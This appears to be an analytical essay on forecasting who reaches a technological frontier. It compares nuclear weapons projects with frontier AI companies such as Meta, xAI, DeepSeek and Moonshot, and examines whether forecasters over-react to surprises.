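A well-managed project can also lack experience. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge drawn by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and share it in documents. Tacit knowledge hasn't been written down, and perhaps couldn't be. People acquire it by doing the work, usually alongside someone who already knows how.

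Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, a particle accelerator that the physicist Ernest Lawrence and his group built at Berkeley in the 1930s. The group published many papers on it, but other laboratories still struggled to build one without someone who had worked on one before. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he hired a Berkeley graduate.

Bomb designers also needed skills that they could not get from documents. Soviet scientists had documents about the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still needed four years to create the industry and skills to make their own, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took. The United States founded a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952. Its staff had access to everything that Los Alamos, the first laboratory, had written down, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak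 to knock over the tower that held the device. Inexperience was only part of the reason, since the Livermore designers were also trying new materials and designs. Dennis reports that turning an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer takes about ten years, and that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about fifty such designers.

Copying someone else's design can even slow a programme down. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but Dennis thinks this hardly accelerated Pakistan's work. Pakistan's centrifuges came from plans that the engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen from a European company. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, describes the plans as incomplete and inaccurate, with no explanation of why the designers had chosen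 particular materials or dimensions. He cites an estimate that the resulting design took six years to complete, while countries that developed simpler centrifuges themselves took an average of two.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge would probably make a project slower and more expensive rather than stop it. This lack alone cannot explain the slowdown since 1970, because the Manhattan Project's designers had no experience of building bombs and were among the fastest. They did have a great deal of experience in related fields such as experimental physics, metallurgy and electronics, which many later projects lacked. The need for tacit knowledge can also shrink over time. For example, one technique for copying DNA used to require a technician with exceptional manual skill, but laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

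### Other explanations for the slowdown

Export controls are the most obvious alternative explanation. Hymans replies that they were weak until the early 1990s, twenty years after the slowdown began, and that inspectors and Western intelligence missed Iraq's project until the 1991 war. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examines how twenty countries developed centrifuges and finds that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s model without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. MIT News reports his conclusion that current policies would not have prevented past cases. Controls probably do more harm to a project that imports parts because its own engineers cannot make them.

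Foreign pressure is a stronger objection. American pressure ended South Korea's project, the Gulf War stopped Iraq's, and an Israeli air raid in 2007 destroyed much of Syria's. Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer in the discussion, suggests that Brazil had less need for a bomb once its security improved. That leaves Libya and Yugoslavia as the clearest failures with internal causes. By the time President Tito wanted a bomb, thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers had left for better careers in the West. Kampani attributes the failure to this brain drain rather than to a meddling leader.

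Hymans argues that of the six projects that failed, only Iraq's had made much progress before it stopped, and that outsiders mostly ended projects that were already failing. This is plausible for Libya, which tried for decades, but less convincing for South Korea, which came under American pressure within a few years of starting. Many successful projects would not have had a bomb that early on either.

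Pressure may also have changed which countries tried. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller finds that since the late 1970s US sanctions have failed to halt projects already under way but have deterred states from starting them. The deterred states were probably those with the most trade and American support to lose, and many of those were well run. Their absence would have lowered the success rate even if no country had become worse at managing nuclear projects. Hymans would still be right that badly run projects tend to fail, but American policy would have caused part of the decline.

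Secrecy made the later projects harder too. In SpaceWar's *A look at how countries go nuclear and why some do not*, the political scientist Vipin Narang calls South Africa the only country that has succeeded by hiding its programme. Discovery usually causes a crisis in which the great powers try to stop the work. Kampani points out that a secret project also lacks outside reviewers who might catch its mistakes.

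Some analysts think projects slow down because leaders lose interest. Hymans believes leaders usually lose interest because the project is going badly, and notes that France did well with lukewarm political support. Fuhrmann finds it hard to explain the speed of the American project without the Second World War.

The result also depends on what counts as a dedicated project and when it began. Sweden's programme is not counted. Scholars put it in the same category as Japan's early research, although Montgomery describes it as much more advanced. Yugoslavia counts as a late project because Tito ordered a bomb after India's test in 1974, but he had supported a suspicious nuclear programme since the late 1940s. If both countries were counted as early failures, seven of nine early projects would have succeeded, compared with three of nine later ones. The probability that chance alone would produce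 a difference at least as large as the observed one would rise from 0.6 per cent to about 8 per cent.

The link between institutions and success is weaker than the link with dates. Fuhrmann lists ten of the seventeen countries as scoring low on the index of government capacity that Hymans used. Four of the ten got a bomb (China, India, North Korea and Pakistan), as did six of the other seven. A difference at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Hymans calls the index very crude, and he has a point, since it rates India as weak although he considers its civil service strong. His own ratings come from detailed case studies, which other scholars cannot easily repeat. A historian who knows that a bomb worked may also see more skill in the people who ran the project.

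His count is therefore more useful to a forecaster than his explanation. Whichever cause mattered most, committed nuclear projects since 1970 have failed or stalled more often than they have succeeded.

### Rich AI companies that fell behind

Some of the world's richest companies have had disappointing results in AI, while two companies founded in 2023 rose quickly. The table compares six companies. The capital spending figures cover each company as a whole, including data centres that serve customers, so they overstate spending on model training.

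| Company | Money | Staff and management | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Capital spending of $72 billion in 2025 | New AI chief and research group in June 2025; about 600 AI jobs cut that October | Weak Llama 4 in April 2025; two months behind the leaders in April 2026 |
| Apple | Capital spending of about $13 billion in fiscal 2025 | Took Siri away from its AI chief in March 2025; announced his retirement that December | Improved Siri postponed; chose Google's models in January 2026 |
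| Microsoft | Capital spending of about $88 billion in fiscal 2025, and about $13 billion for OpenAI | Hired most of the startup Inflection's staff in March 2024 | First large model of its own in August 2025, well below the leaders |
| Amazon | Capital spending of about $130 billion in 2025, and $8 billion for Anthropic | Replaced the head of its AI models group in December 2025 | Trains its own models, but not at the frontier |
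| xAI | Raised about $12 billion in 2024 | Half of its twelve founders had left by February 2026 | At or near the frontier |
| Moonshot AI | Raised about $1 billion in early 2024 | Cut advertising in 2025 to concentrate on its models | About five months behind in July 2026 |

Meta is the clearest case of a committed, well-funded effort that failed. It released two versions of Llama 4 in April 2025 and announced a larger one, Behemoth, which it then delayed. A version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation came second on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but the version people could download ranked 32nd.

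Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then intervened personally. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made its founder, Alexandr Wang, head of a new research group. Meta used enormous pay offers to recruit researchers from OpenAI, Google and Apple. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known scientist, announced his departure in November 2025. Muse Spark, the new group's first major model, came out a year after Llama 4 and put Meta back near the frontier.

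Hymans's theory would not have predicted this recovery. Zuckerberg overrode Meta's existing organisation, relied heavily on money to motivate people, and got a much better model. Meta's experience is closer to Braut-Hegghammer's account of Iraq's programme, in which a forceful new manager reorganised a failing project and bought what it needed from outside. Zuckerberg could also see how bad the problem was because Llama 4's poor results were public within days, whereas Saddam depended on what his scientists chose to tell him.

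The other three rich companies are harder to count as failures, because it is unclear that they were trying to lead. Apple's capital spending was less than a fifth of Meta's. In June 2025 its best model ranked behind the thirteen-month-old GPT-4o in Apple's own tests. Apple could have spent far more, but in January 2026 it announced a multi-year agreement to base its models on Google's Gemini. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models, and until October 2025 its contract with OpenAI restricted it from pursuing the most advanced general AI on its own. Microsoft trained its first large model on about 15,000 chips, a small share of its supply. Amazon earns money from Anthropic's models as an investor and supplier of computing power.

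By Hymans's standard, Apple and Microsoft probably had no dedicated frontier project for most of this period. They resemble the countries that could have built nuclear weapons but relied on American protection, except that a company can openly buy the product it has decided not to make. Counting them as management failures would repeat the mistake of treating every rich candidate as a competitor. Amazon is harder to classify because it has trained its own models for years, but its stake in Anthropic gave it less reason to catch up.

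### Newcomers that rose quickly

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023. The company installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days, and in February 2025 it released Grok 3, whose training run was the largest known at the time. Musk is famous for hard deadlines and close personal control, which should have damaged the work according to Hymans's theory. One difference from Kamel's 45-day deadline is that xAI was buying and installing chips that already worked, while Obeidi's team was still learning how to make a centrifuge. A deadline is less dangerous when the engineers know the task is possible and can hire people who have done it before.

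Moonshot AI got within months of the leaders with much less funding. Yang Zhilin, a researcher who had trained in the United States, founded it in 2023. At first the company spent heavily on advertising its chatbot, Kimi. It changed strategy in early 2025 and released the open-weight models K2 in July 2025 and K3 a year later. Its success is consistent with the view that technical staff and a clear goal matter, but many other stories about successful small companies would be too.

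Some well-funded newcomers did not last. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and planned one of the world's largest chip clusters. Nine months later, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff. Anyone ranking new companies in mid-2023 by funding and planned chips would have put Inflection above both xAI and Moonshot.

### Did anyone predict these results from resources?

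Forecasts based on resources got some of these companies right. Epoch AI's hardware list and Kumar and Manning's examples of newcomers both included xAI, but Epoch AI also listed Microsoft, and Kumar and Manning also named Inflection. The compute a company has already used for training is a better predictor, because it reflects a decision to compete and some ability to carry it out. Even so, it would not have predicted how weak Llama 4 would be or how close Moonshot would come to the frontier.

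Few forecasters published probabilities for individual companies, so it is impossible to tell how often they overlooked management. SemiAnalysis came closest to doing so with its July 2026 prediction about Meta, which it based partly on the company's spending. Similar reasoning would have favoured Meta a year earlier, when its Llama 4 models were falling behind.

Organisational problems matter less to a forecast when a company can correct them quickly. Meta could hire people who had built better models at rival companies, and they brought much of the tacit knowledge it lacked. Nuclear projects rarely have that option. When the Soviet Union collapsed, most of the weapons scientists who emigrated went to North America and Western Europe, and governments that tried to recruit foreign experts had trouble telling real experts from frauds and spies. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small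 model within weeks and compare a finished model with its rivals on the day it is released. Successful nuclear projects begun since 1970 took 17 years on average. Meta went from an embarrassing release to a competitive one in a year, so a forecaster who ruled it out in 2025 because of its management would have been wrong.

The evidence about AI management is also weaker than the evidence about Iraq. Historians have had archives and interviews with Iraqi scientists, and they still disagree about Kamel. Most of what outsiders know about AI companies comes from journalists, who often rely on former employees. These journalists look for the causes of a failure after it is widely known. Half of xAI's founders left, which would look like an obvious cause of failure if its models had been poor. To test whether management predicts success, someone would have to rate the companies before their next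 models come out and compare the ratings with the results.

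## Do forecasters over-react to surprises?

Meta's weak models in 2025 and its recovery a year later both gave observers reason to change their minds about the company. Surprises help forecasters by revealing mistaken assumptions. Critics say nuclear forecasters changed their minds too much, and that one unexpected test led them to expect bombs in many unrelated countries. Whether this criticism is fair depends on how much each surprise should have changed their forecasts.

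### How much should a surprise change a forecast?

For probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the answer. The forecaster takes the old odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the new evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it is not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a forecaster gives a country a 10 per cent chance of building a bomb, or odds of 1 to 9, and then its neighbour tests one. If that test is twice as likely when the country will go on to build a bomb as when it will not, the odds rise to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. A forecaster who jumps to 50 per cent is treating the test as nine times as likely in the first case as in the second.

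Nobody knows the exact ratio for a real event, but one can still ask how far the forecast moved, how far the evidence justified moving it, and what happened next. In a single case the outcome is the weakest guide, since a perfectly sound forecast of 18 per cent fails more than four times in five. With many forecasts, an analyst can estimate *b* in

outcome − new forecast = *a* + *b* × (new forecast − old forecast).

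If forecasters update correctly, *b* is zero, because the size of a revision does not predict the remaining error. A negative *b* means that they over-react, so outcomes tend to fall below the forecast after large upward revisions. A positive *b* means that they revise their forecasts too little. Nuclear surprises have been far too few to estimate *b*, so each one has to be judged on its own evidence.

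### The Soviet bomb: too little movement

In its first estimate, in October 1946, US intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) says that further work made the estimate more precise but less accurate. By July 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible. It reissued those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

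The analysts underestimated the Soviet uranium supply because they trusted prewar geological surveys, which showed little high-grade ore, over newer evidence. In January 1947, reports from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, showed that it was shipping 30 tons of purified calcium a month, while the whole United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity can separate uranium metal from ore, and Steury writes that such a quantity had no other plausible use. It was enough to make as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In a report that June, analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large reactors but concluded that Soviet ore reserves could not support them. The Soviets were already mining usable ore in the Urals.

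The first Soviet nuclear test did not immediately change the forecast. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* describes a paper in which CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 date about three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it. Their office was so absorbed in broad questions about Soviet intentions that it had little contact with scientific intelligence.

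After the Soviet Union got the bomb four years earlier than expected, forecasts of the size of its arsenal were too high. In 1950 the National Security Council's planners expected as many as 200 Soviet weapons by mid-1954, which Yusuf calls a gross overestimate. Part of the increase in the forecasts was reasonable, because the Soviet Union had four more years to build weapons.

### China's bomb and two reactions to it

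China's test of 16 October 1964 was less of a surprise than the Soviet one. Satellite photographs had revealed the test site that summer, and on 29 September the State Department publicly predicted the test in order to soften its effect on world opinion (National Security Archive, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, 2014).

The intelligence agencies still got the date wrong. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion*, dated 26 August 1964, said that the site could be ready in about two months. On balance, though, the agencies expected no test before the end of the year, because the only Chinese production reactor they knew of could not have supplied enough plutonium before mid-1965. They admitted it was incongruous to prepare a site without having a device nearly ready. The device turned out to contain enriched uranium, which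 was probably the biggest surprise of the episode. The uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou that the Americans knew about but did not think had run long enough. As at Bitterfeld, analysts had discounted a visible sign of progress because their calculations about materials ruled it out.

Leonard Beaton's forecasts are the best-known case of apparent over-reaction. In 1962, he and John Maddox thought the right incentives could keep capable countries from building nuclear weapons. In 1966, he said there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995. The actual number in 1995 was eight, including undeclared ones.

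The Chinese test justified some change, because it showed that a poor country could build a bomb after losing its main foreign helper, and it gave India a strong motive to do the same. It was much less relevant to Greece, Mexico and Finland, all of which Yusuf finds on Beaton's list for 1995. If the test is why Beaton changed his forecast, he changed it far too much. But the timing is the only evidence that it was the reason. Beaton also wrote that arms control agreements could alter the course he described, so he may have meant the number partly as a warning.

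The American agencies reacted more selectively. Within days of the Chinese test, they gave better than even odds that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons in the next few years, according to the National Security Archive. They were too early, since India did not explode a device for almost ten years. But they had good reason to single out India, having written in 1961 that a Chinese test would greatly strengthen the case for an Indian bomb. Forecasters who say in advance what an event would mean are less likely to over-react when it occurs.

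Their other changes were less stable. In October 1964 the agencies also thought Israeli and Swedish weapons programmes more likely than before. Six weeks later a CIA report concluded that Israel had probably decided against building weapons and that Sweden would probably not start a programme that decade. The report was right about Sweden but wrong about Israel, which had a weapon by May 1967.

### India's test and the list of ten

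India's nuclear test in May 1974 surprised the United States partly because few people were looking for it. Burr writes in *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* that policymakers had given the Indian programme a fairly low priority. The Intelligence Community Staff's *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974) blamed this low priority and poor communication between analysts and the people who collected information for them. Both are reasons to watch suspected programmes more closely, but not to think that there are more of them.

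The first formal estimate after India's nuclear test, *Special National Intelligence Estimate 4–1–74* (1974), was restrained. The agencies wrote that Spain, Iran, Egypt, Pakistan, Brazil and South Korea would each need at least a decade to develop weapons, though one of them might set off a demonstration device sooner. Ten years later, none of the six had tested a device. The National Security Archive notes that the agencies also believed Israel had already stockpiled a few weapons, which was correct.

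Forecasts had become more pessimistic by December 1975. The first chapter of the CIA's *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1975) is headed "Further proliferation seems inevitable". The paper lists ten countries with the potential and the incentives to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. On this view, the United States could realistically do no more than delay the emergence of new nuclear powers and space them out.

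The 1966 estimate named only India as likely to start a programme soon, but comparing that one country with these ten exaggerates the change, because the two numbers measure different things. The estimate also called Israel a serious contender and discussed at least seven other possible nuclear states: Pakistan, South Africa, Egypt, Australia, Switzerland, Taiwan and Indonesia. By 1975 India had tested and the agencies thought that Israel had weapons, so neither was still a candidate. Without those two, the list grew from seven names to ten, and four of the seven were still on it.

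Six of the ten countries (Brazil, Iran, Libya, Pakistan, South Africa and South Korea) appear in Hymans's count of dedicated weapons projects, and Taiwan also worked on weapons. Only Pakistan and South Africa succeeded. The CIA forecast was therefore mostly right about which countries would try, but wrong that little could stop them.

Some officials went further. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* reported to President Ford that Taiwan would probably have an initial capability in five years, that South Korea could have one in ten, and that Argentina could have nuclear explosives in ten, with Brazil close behind. None of the four ever built a bomb. American pressure is part of the reason in Taiwan and South Korea, and "could" allows for a government deciding not to build one. The agencies' December 1975 update, *Memorandum to Holders of Special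 National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 4-1-74*, similarly gives the earliest dates when it would be technically feasible for various countries to have a device, which an alarmed reader could easily have taken for predictions.

Independent experts again made the most extreme forecasts. Yusuf reports that in 1977 Lewis Dunn and William Overholt described five possible chains in which one country's bomb would provoke the next. The chains included more than twenty countries, among them Chile, Venezuela and the Philippines. Of these countries, only Pakistan went on to build weapons, apart from India and Israel, whose programs were already further along.

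The agencies' lasting loss of confidence in international safeguards after 1974, which Lavoy recounts, was justified, but their general pessimism went on too long. In 1966 they had expected safeguards to detect any significant diversion of nuclear material, but India then made its explosive in ostensibly peaceful facilities. In a 1982 estimate, the agencies still treated further proliferation as more a question of when than of whether. In 1985 the National Intelligence Council, which was responsible for the estimates, concluded that developing countries' incentives to build weapons had been weaker than analysts once thought.

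Such pessimism may persist because forecasters remember some surprises better than others. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that experts remember the countries that unexpectedly built a bomb and forget the larger number that unexpectedly did not. When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, intelligence agencies were surprised, and they remained suspicious long after inspections had ended. Pelopidas attributes part of the bias to the word "proliferation", a term from biology that suggests weapons multiply on their own, as cells do. Forecasters who learn only from unexpected bombs will keep raising their estimates of proliferation. The bias is only a tendency, since Miller's data show that US analysts learned from their false alarms about Sweden, Italy and others after 1958.

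### Iraq, Libya and Syria

The political scientist Cullen Nutt has a more specific theory, which *Article Review 119* (Bakich 2019) summarises and criticises. In Nutt's view, an intelligence agency's most recent major failure determines how much proof it demands next time. After missing a threat, an agency collects more intelligence, considers far-fetched possibilities and reaches a firm conclusion on weaker evidence, whereas after a false alarm it waits for an airtight case. A failure counts as major only if both the agency and policymakers agree that it was a major failure and that it seriously harmed the country or risked doing so. Nutt considers a judgement urgent if the agency reaches a firm conclusion earlier than others in a similar position.

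Lowering the standard of proof is different from raising the probability. Suppose that a false alarm costs *A* and a missed programme costs *M*. An agency that wants to minimise its expected losses should sound the alarm when the probability of a programme exceeds

*A* / (*A* + *M*).

If missing a programme is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the agency should act once it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a programme exists. After a painful miss, the agency may decide that *M* is larger than it had thought, and it can then reasonably act on less evidence. But it should not also tell policymakers that the programme is more likely to exist.

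The relative harm from false alarms and missed threats varies a great deal. In *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues), Joshua Rovner points out that a false alarm about a German bomb during the Second World War would have done the Allies little harm, while missing a real one could have been disastrous. In 2003, a false alarm about Iraq helped to start a war.

The false alarm over Iraq's nuclear programme stemmed from an earlier failure to detect it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large enrichment effort that Western intelligence had missed. In October 2002, US agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a weapon within the decade, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. The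 presidential commission that examined the failure concluded in 2005 that the shock of 1991 had made analysts determined not to underestimate Iraq again.

The 1991 discoveries justified only a limited change in analysts' estimates. Suppose analysts start with a 30 per cent chance that Iraq has a hidden programme and expect to miss such a programme one time in ten. If they look and find nothing, the probability falls to about 4 per cent. Suppose they then learn, as they did in 1991, that they are much worse at detection, and now expect to miss a programme seven times in ten. Finding nothing lowers the probability only to 23 per cent. However poor their detection is, finding nothing cannot raise the probability above the original 30 per cent, so the agencies needed positive evidence to go higher. Their most important evidence was Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes. The tubes were for rockets,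 but the agencies took them for centrifuge parts, even though the government's own centrifuge experts doubted it.

Experts were also slow to accept the result. When no weapons turned up in 2003, they first suggested that Iraq had moved them to Syria or destroyed them just before the invasion, according to Pelopidas.

Nutt tests the theory on Libya and Syria, where American and Israeli agencies were watching the same country after different failures.

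| | Last major failure | Judgment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, United States | Missed the attacks of 11 September 2001 | Urgent | Uncovered the programme |
| Libya, Israel | None of comparable weight | Sceptical | Missed the programme |
| Syria, Israel | Missed the Libyan programme | Urgent | Obtained photographs of a reactor |
| Syria, United States | False alarm about Iraq | Sceptical | Reported a weapons programme with "low confidence" |

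American and British intelligence had been following the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan since at least 1996. After September 2001 the CIA put far more resources into work on proliferation and took greater risks. In a 2001 estimate the US agencies linked Khan directly to Libya's nuclear programme, although they knew little about what was happening there. In October 2003 the Americans and British had a ship carrying centrifuges to Tripoli seized, and Libya agreed to give up its programme that December. The announcement surprised the Israelis, who had found it hard to believe that one scientist could supply a whole country with weapons technology.

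Israel and the United States had very similar information about a mysterious building near the Euphrates in Syria. The Israelis investigated it and in 2007 gave the CIA photographs from inside, which showed Syrians and North Koreans working at a nuclear reactor. American officials still expressed only low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, and Vice President Dick Cheney, who kept pressing the question, could not change their assessment.

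The urgent agency was closer to the truth in both cases, but both countries had something to hide, so the cases are weak evidence about which standard is better. Iraq had nothing to hide in 2002, and the urgent judgment was wrong.

Bakich finds the theory plausible but too narrow. Before the attacks of 2001, US agencies failed above all to foresee terrorism, so on this theory they should have treated terrorism with more urgency afterwards too. Yet they remained sceptical about links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, even though there were scattered reports of such links and political leaders wanted to believe them. Different groups of analysts seem to have drawn different lessons from the same failure, and Nutt does not explain why. Bakich also questions Nutt's suggestion that scepticism after Iraq made the agencies more accurate about Iran in 2007, because a lack of evidence could explain their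 caution equally well.

The 2002 Iraq estimate also cannot show whether only the latest failure matters. By then the US agencies had two misses behind them, one from 1991 and one from 2001, and both would have lowered their standard of proof. Nutt's theory is most useful as a reminder to check whether a forecaster has just missed something important, because such a forecaster is likely to over-predict it for a while.

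### DeepSeek's R1

Many people in the AI industry had that experience in January 2025. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. On DeepSeek's own tests, R1 was about as good at mathematics and programming as OpenAI's o1, then the leading reasoning model. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost only about $5.6 million.

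On 27 January shares in Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, fell 17 per cent. The company lost almost $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss of any American company until then. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that surprised the United States in October 1957.

The 17 per cent fall in Nvidia's share price in a day gives a rough idea of how much investors changed their minds, although a share price is not a forecast of who will reach the frontier. If investors believed that cheap training would halve Nvidia's value, the fall means that they raised the probability of cheap training by about 34 percentage points.

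Little had happened that day to justify the fall. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million cost of V3 a month earlier, and R1 had been out for a week. The $5.6 million left out research, failed experiments and the purchase of chips. By July 2025 Nvidia had more than recovered and had become the first company worth $4 trillion. A recovery does not prove that the fall was a mistake, since other news also moves share prices. But the leading companies went on to spend more on chips, the opposite of what the sellers feared.

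R1 was much better evidence about the lag between Chinese and American models. DeepSeek matched o1 a little over four months after OpenAI released a preview of it on 12 September 2024, whereas Chinese developers had taken fourteen months to pass GPT-4. A forecaster who had expected a lag of about ten months had good reason to shorten that estimate, but not to expect the lag to disappear.

Measurements since then support a moderate revision, although they show different trends. Epoch AI's long-run average and CAISI's test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro put Chinese models seven or eight months behind, whereas on the Artificial Analysis index the lag of the best open models fell from almost ten months just before R1 to about two. Across a wider set of tests, the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. By spring 2026 it was roughly four to six months on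 tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. Only the most favourable of these figures could support the conclusion that China had caught up. A forecaster who had moved halfway in January 2025, from ten months to seven, would have been close to most of the figures.

Predictions made that month were wrong in both directions. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the right lesson was that open models were surpassing closed ones, but closed models still lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, an estimate that has held up well. He also expected the period when several companies could make good reasoning models to end quickly as developers scaled up training, but several Chinese companies were still within months of the leaders in 2026. Amodei was arguing for tighter controls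 on chip exports to China, and his company competes with DeepSeek, so he had reasons to play down R1.

Andreessen's comparison with Sputnik is more apt than he probably intended, because US agencies appear to have over-reacted to Sputnik. The launch was real evidence of Soviet skill with rockets. But two months later, in December 1957, the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles deployed by mid-1961, when the actual number, according to Yusuf, was four.

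### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 set off a similar debate when it appeared on 16 July 2026. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index and first on a test of building attractive web pages.

These results were weaker evidence than they looked. Moonshot chose the benchmarks itself, and scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work. None tested long documents, cyber ability or biology, and the mathematics was not very demanding. The results support the narrower conclusion that K3 was comparable to American frontier models at programming.

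Several people guessed K3's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index before there was enough data to calculate it, which allows an unusually direct check for over-reaction. All of the guesses were too high.

| Estimate | Score on the index |
|---|---|
| scaling01's readers | 158 to 159 |
| Another analyst, Teortaxes | 157 to 158 |
| scaling01's own guess | 156 to 157 |
| Formula based on the Artificial Analysis index | 158.3 |
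| Preliminary score from test results | 155.5 |

The best models gain about 14 points a year on this index, so the midpoints of these guesses were too high by one to two and a half months of progress. This is a small over-reaction, and it may not be real, since the 90 per cent interval for the preliminary score runs from 153.9 to 158.2. The formula's error also suggests that part of the overestimate came from the Artificial Analysis index, which tends to overrate Chinese models, rather than from excitement. On Epoch AI's difficult mathematics tests, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

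Moonshot's K3 was about a month ahead of the trend for Chinese models on two indices, which was a good result for the company but gave forecasters no reason to think that the race had changed. The trend lines that scaling01 fitted to earlier releases put Chinese models 6.1 months behind on Epoch AI's index, and K3 was at most 5.3 months behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, the trend was 2.9 months and K3 was about 1.5 months behind. scaling01 says that only further Chinese releases will show whether K3 broke the trend or was an outlier.

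The later evidence is limited. The British and American government tests of K3 covered only hacking, where it was well behind, and Epoch AI's autumn estimates covered open models in general on two narrow sets of skills. The clearest check will come in March 2027, when Sentinel's forecast of a Chinese model scoring at least 160 on Epoch AI's index comes due and scaling01's trend line for Chinese models reaches 161.

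### Dismissing the followers

New models come out at intervals, which alone can mislead a forecaster in either direction. Suppose the frontier advances steadily and a follower releases a model every six months, each as good as the best models of five months earlier. The follower is five months behind on release day and eleven months behind just before its next release, when its newest model is six months old, so its average lag is eight months. A forecaster who looks only on release days will think the follower is catching up, and one who looks just before them will think it is falling further behind, although its average lag hasn't changed.

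Like a long wait, a new American model can make followers seem to have slowed down. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their strongest models in July 2026 because the legal position was uncertain. It argues that nobody would have talked about China catching up if OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had already been out. That may be right, but K3 would have been just as good, and it would still have matched the American models of about five months earlier. A stronger American model is a reason to expect followers to take longer to reach the new level, but it does not show that they have slowed down.

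Some people do seem to make this mistake. Three months after GPT-4's release, when no Chinese model was close to it, Sam Altman said that competing with OpenAI was hopeless. Eric Schmidt said China was two or three years behind in May 2024, the month a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Two remarks are too few to show how common the error is, and either man might have said the same at another time. Some forecasters have avoided it. After Anthropic announced its unusually strong Mythos Preview in April 2026, Sentinel's forecasters and scaling01 both expected followers to match it within a year.

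The nuclear record has a clearer example in American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb. After the United States built its own in 1945, the people who knew most about the difficulty were among the worst at predicting who would do it next. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union would need 20 years, and President Truman thought it would never succeed, according to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*. Groves had asked the companies that built the American plants. An official at the chemical company DuPont told him that Soviet mechanics were so poor that they let machinery pound itself to pieces. A vice president of Union Carbide thought one type of enrichment plant would take the Soviets at least ten years. The president of DuPont came closer, estimating that they could build a plant like the American plutonium works in four or five years if they had the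 basic plans. In 1948, a year before the Soviets built their bomb, Groves told the public that they could not have done so in less than a decade even with complete American blueprints.

Houghton attributes the error to mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would have to do everything as the Americans had done it. But the Soviets had advantages as followers. They had spies, published American information and German scientists, and, as Steury stresses, they knew that a bomb would work. AI developers who follow the leaders also know which approaches have succeeded. scaling01 suggests this as one possible reason why Chinese models have recently improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, along with distillation and a concentration on skills that the index measures. A forecaster who assumes that followers must work as hard as the leaders did will expect them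 to succeed later than they do.

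## How fast can AI capability spread by copying?

Followers can also copy the leader's work, which may save them far more time than just knowing that it succeeded. The time saved depends on what they can copy.

### What spies and smugglers could hand over

Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, about six weeks before the first test. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was close to a copy. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two. But the Soviets still had to obtain uranium ore, build a reactor to turn uranium into plutonium, and build a plant to separate it from the spent fuel. Their first production reactor did not start up until June 1948.

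A. Q. Khan sold equipment as well as information. From the mid-1990s, his network supplied Libya with about 20 complete centrifuges and most of the parts for 200 more. Libya also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a better design and obtained drawings of a Chinese bomb. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, it had produced no enriched uranium.

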